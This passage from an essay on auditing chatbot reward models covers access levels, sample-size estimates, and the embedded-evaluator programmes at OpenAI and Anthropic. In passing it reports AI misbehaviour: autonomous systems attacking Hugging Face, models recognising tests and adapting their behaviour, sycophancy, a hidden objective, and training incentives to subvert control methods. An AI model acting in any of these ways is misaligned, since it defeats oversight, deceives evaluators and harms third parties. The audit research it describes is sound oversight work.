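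Instructions are the easiest cause to test. Many developers sell access through a programming interface that lets customers write their own system prompt, so an auditor can test the model without the product's instructions. If a habit vanishes, those instructions probably caused it. If it only weakens, they may have been adding to something learned in training. An auditor can also give the same instructions to an unrelated model. OpenAI has published much of the Nerdy prompt, and the published part includes an instruction to use playful language but doesn't mention any creature. If other companies' models started talking about goblins when given this prompt, the prompt would be enough to explain the habit. If they didn't, OpenAI's training would become a more likely cause.

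An auditor can easily overlook a model's settings as a cause of differences in its outputs. Parikh found that 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning on than with it off. With reasoning on, the average answer was about one and a half times as probable, judged by other models' answers. An auditor who compared one version with reasoning and another without it could mistake this shift for the effect of a new reward.

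Comparing successive versions of a model is most useful when they share a pretrained model, because that holds pretraining constant. According to DeepSeek, V3-0324 and V3.2 both descend from the V3 pretrained model. Yet their most frequent answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories, and V3.2's answers were far more varied, so something after the original pretraining must have changed the answers. But V3.2 had both further training on text and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, and an auditor can't tell from the outputs how much each contributed.

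It is hard to identify a model's teacher from its outputs. Models from the same family share unusual answers more often than chance would predict. In Parikh's census, the nearest match was a relative for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected. But none of the 5,460 individual pairs stood out once Parikh allowed for how often and how far each model strays from popular answers. The method could support a suspicion about a teacher that the developer has named, but it couldn't pick one from a list of candidates.

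The last three tests in the table need material from inside the developer, unless the developer publishes everything, as the Allen Institute (Ai2) does for Olmo. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire used this material to trace a harmful behaviour in Olmo 2 to DPO, the preference stage. The published versions from before and after DPO show when the behaviour emerged. To look for its cause, Goodfire ranked the preference data by likely influence, then either deleted the 30,000 highest-ranked comparisons or swapped their winners and losers, and repeated DPO from the same SFT version. Goodfire's Leon Bergen told Ai2 that an open pipeline meant the researchers "didn't have to guess" which part had produced an effect.

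An auditor of a closed chatbot can apply such results only by analogy. If list use grew mainly during DPO in three open pipelines, the auditor could reasonably suspect that preference training had the same effect in a commercial model. There would be less reason to suspect this for habits that open models hardly have, such as the Mandarin construction, because the commercial pipelines evidently contain something that the open ones lack.

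## What access would let outside auditors settle the question?

An auditor could settle most claims about a hidden reward model if they could submit answers to it for scoring and see a sample of scored answers from training. The scores on the submitted answers would show what the reward model favours, and the training sample would show whether the chatbot wrote that kind of answer often enough during training to learn from it. Neither kind of access requires the chatbot's weights, but ordinary users of a closed chatbot don't have either.

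### What each level of access can establish

An auditor who has only a model's text can show that the model has a habit, as long as there is another model to compare it with. If open reward models or human votes show the same preference, a reward becomes a more plausible cause, but the auditor still can't rule out that the habit came from example answers, a teacher model or pretraining.

Token probabilities let an auditor measure rare habits. Suppose a policy puts three spaces between words about once in 100,000 gaps. An auditor reading its answers would need about a million words to see this ten times, but one who could submit a text containing triple spaces would get their probability from a single request. The service would have to report probabilities for text the auditor supplies, not only for tokens the model chose. Even then, the result would describe the policy's habits rather than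 the reward model's preferences, because one model's probabilities combine the effects of every stage of training.

With access to the reference model, an auditor can separate the effects of training against the reward from those of pretraining and SFT. If a habit is stronger in the finished policy than in the reference model, that is good evidence that the reward favours it, though not proof, because habits can also grow during this training even when the reward doesn't favour them. To estimate the relative strength of two preferences, the auditor also needs some knowledge of the training method.

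A developer can give this kind of access by hosting the reference model and letting auditors send prompts, without handing over the model file. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. A checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning would serve as the reference model if the auditors knew which training stage it came from.

An auditor who can query the reward model doesn't have to infer scores from habits. The auditor writes pairs of answers that differ in one feature and compares their scores. If the feature adds $b$ points on average, and the score differences have a standard deviation of $s$, the number of pairs needed is roughly

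$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\, s}{b}\right)^2$$

This calculation uses the same false-alarm risk and detection rate as the earlier formula for counting habits. For a list bonus of 0.64 points and an $s$ of 1.5, about 43 pairs are enough. A bonus of 0.1 points, roughly what Juzek and Ward's raters gave to overused words, would take about 1,800 pairs. The calculation doesn't depend on the policy's own habits or on β, so the auditor can test triple spaces as easily as lists.

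Such queries support reward and strength claims about one scorer, but the policy responds to all its scorers together. An auditor who queried only Reflection's reward model, for example, would have missed the company's separate length penalty. Developers also update reward models during training. The auditor therefore needs to query the combined reward, in the versions the policy trained against. With enough scores, the auditor could train a close copy of the reward model, but would still have to work out what the copy favours, perhaps with a method like ARGO.

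The most useful training records for connecting a reward to a behaviour are the answers the policy wrote during training, their scores, and intermediate checkpoints. With these, an auditor could count how often the behaviour appeared, calculate how much higher answers with it scored, and check whether it spread while a particular reward was in use. If several explanations remain, the developer can retrain the policy with one reward removed, which is the strongest test but also the most expensive. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective.

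| Access | Habit claim | Reward claim | Strength claim | Full reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Yes, against a chosen baseline | Suspicion only | No | No |
| Token probabilities | Yes, including rare habits | Suspicion only | No | No |
| Reference model | Yes | Good evidence, but not proof | Relative sizes, if the auditor knows the training method | No |
| Reward-model queries | Not on their own | Yes, for the scorer queried | Yes, in points | A close copy, given enough queries |
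| Training records and weights | Yes | Yes, with retraining where the cause is in doubt | Yes | Yes, if they include every part of the reward |

### Practical obstacles to auditing from text

Even text-only audits of commercial chatbots are harder than they sound, because the reference model is usually unavailable and auditors lose access to older versions when the developer retires them. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days, so anyone comparing it with its predecessor had little time to collect answers. Auditors can prepare by sending every new release the same prompts and saving the answers, but they can't ask a retired model new questions. An archive of short factual answers, for example, won't help someone who later wants to study metaphors.

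Many services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none at all. Auditors can estimate probabilities by sampling, but this gets expensive for rare habits. Measuring a habit's rate to within a tenth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,300 answers if the rate is 5% and about 384,000 if it is 0.1%.

Consumer apps often add instructions that users can't see, so an auditor who uses the API may test a different combination of model and instructions from the one most people use. The developer can also change the instructions, or the model behind a name, without telling customers. If a change halfway through an audit raises the rate of flattering openings from 5% to 10%, the auditor will report about 7.5%, a rate that neither version had. Collecting a few hundred answers every week would make such changes easier to spot.

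Terms of use are a less predictable obstacle. They commonly forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or use its answers to build competing models. Auditors who train a classifier to tell two chatbots apart, or fit a reward network to tens of thousands of answers, aren't building a rival chatbot, but a university's lawyers might still hesitate, and the developer can close an auditor's account. An explicit exemption for good-faith research would remove that risk.

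Collecting enough answers for an audit would cost relatively little. Contrastive IRL worked best with about 50,000 answers from the trained policy. At 500 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, these would cost $250. If the chatbot also produced 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer and the developer charged for them, the total would be $2,750. Most of the expense would probably come from repeating the work for every release and paying people to design the prompts and check the results.

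### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than prompts and answers. They distinguish white-box access to a model's weights and internal activity from outside-the-box access to information about how the developer made and deployed it. Reward scores and training records fall under outside-the-box access. This access seems more valuable for questions about rewards, since auditors could have solved the auditing game by searching the training data, without looking inside the model.

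An incident in 2026 strengthened the case for opening training records. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the nonprofit evaluator METR called for independent investigations of such misbehaviour. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which is a question about what training rewarded. METR thinks investigators would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

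*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It argues that sending prompts produces concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is now too strong because, as Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes, recent models have shown that they can distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour. This is probably a smaller problem for audits of formatting than for audits of deception, since a model has little reason to write fewer lists during a test.

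Deeper access can't replace independent black-box monitoring. Auditors can do it without the developer's permission and publish every prompt and answer, and other people can repeat the work while the model is still available. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Her point is about the risk of losing control of AI, but it applies to reward models too. An assessor who reports privately that a reward looked fine gives other researchers nothing to check. Counting goblins in successive models would have taken little effort and produced evidence that anyone could verify. It would also have given an assessor inside OpenAI a reason to ask for the scores.

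Developers have real reasons to limit deeper access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and their weights are increasingly a matter of national security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that details of compute or training are commercially sensitive. A reward model is mainly a trade secret, since a competitor that could query one freely could use it to train its own chatbot.

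A company has reason to keep its scorer private if it also uses it to filter or judge other people's text, because anyone who knew the scorer's quirks could write text to exploit them. Auditors also have reason to keep their test prompts secret. A developer that knew the prompts could train on them, and the chatbot might then pass the test while still showing the habit on other prompts.

These concerns are a better reason to restrict queries than to refuse them. A developer could have auditors work on its premises, cap the number of pairs they submit and tell them only which answer in each pair scored higher. If the score differences follow a bell curve, the list version would win about two thirds of pairs with the bonus of 0.64 points and the $s$ of 1.5 used above. The auditor could use that win rate to calculate the bonus as a multiple of $s$, and could still compare bonuses between features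 if $s$ is similar for each. A few thousand such results would be of limited use to a competitor, because developers fit reward models to up to millions of human judgements.

### What developers let outsiders see in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic began giving METR staff that kind of access in October.

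According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Whether they can query a reward model therefore depends on whether those teams can. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them. Under older terms, it could have blocked publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under those older terms, with only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic made no redactions to their review.

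Redactions can still remove much of what other researchers would want. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The relative weights in a reward model could well fit that description, so an assessor might be free to report that a reward favoured flattery, but not by how much.

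OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on their needs, assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff, according to OpenAI's list as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The list doesn't mention reward models or reward scores, although the source code and training data could include them.

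Apollo Research's assignment comes closest to an investigation of rewards. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them. For the first stage, they get selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions.

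METR may get better data from its assignment at OpenAI, where it can sample checkpoints and read training answers from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. If the answers come with their scores, METR could repeat the comparison that exposed the Nerdy reward.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It can read some models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* doesn't mention reward models, but Transluce can request further access. It will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined, so the public would at least learn if OpenAI refused a request for reward scores. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help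 OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI limits what the assessors can publish. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This could cover a reference model, since developers don't normally release one. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

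Critics consider the programme much weaker than Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects to the assessors' narrow scopes and their lack of access to the company's internal chat. By her reading, only two of the four organisations may talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Access to scores matters more than access to employees when investigating rewards, but an engineer who remembers which reward changed before the model developed a habit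 could save an assessor weeks of searching.

Even with access, different auditors may not reach comparable results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, told a conference in October that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent for easy comparison, EconoTimes reports. This problem especially affects estimates of reward strength, because two auditors who assume different training methods can rank the same two bonuses in opposite orders.

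### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring developers to disclose rewards. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation includes training methods, key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, includes a form for the same kind of information.

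The Act doesn't require developers to publish this documentation, and a description of what a model is designed to optimise for may leave out what its reward model learned to favour. For example, an accurate description of the Nerdy reward's design, written before anyone compared the scores, would not have mentioned goblins.

Other provisions in the Act and the code, and in California's Senate Bill 53, deal with assessing serious risks, such as loss of control over a model. Apollo Research cites them because models that recognise a test could make those assessments unreliable. Such an assessment might reveal a reward that encouraged deception, but developers can test a finished model for deception without examining what its rewards favoured.

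A disclosure rule could reveal unintended preferences only if it required measurements, such as the average score difference for each feature on a standard list. Those measurements would miss preferences for features not on the list, so assessors would also need to submit their own pairs. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including what access the evaluators should have.
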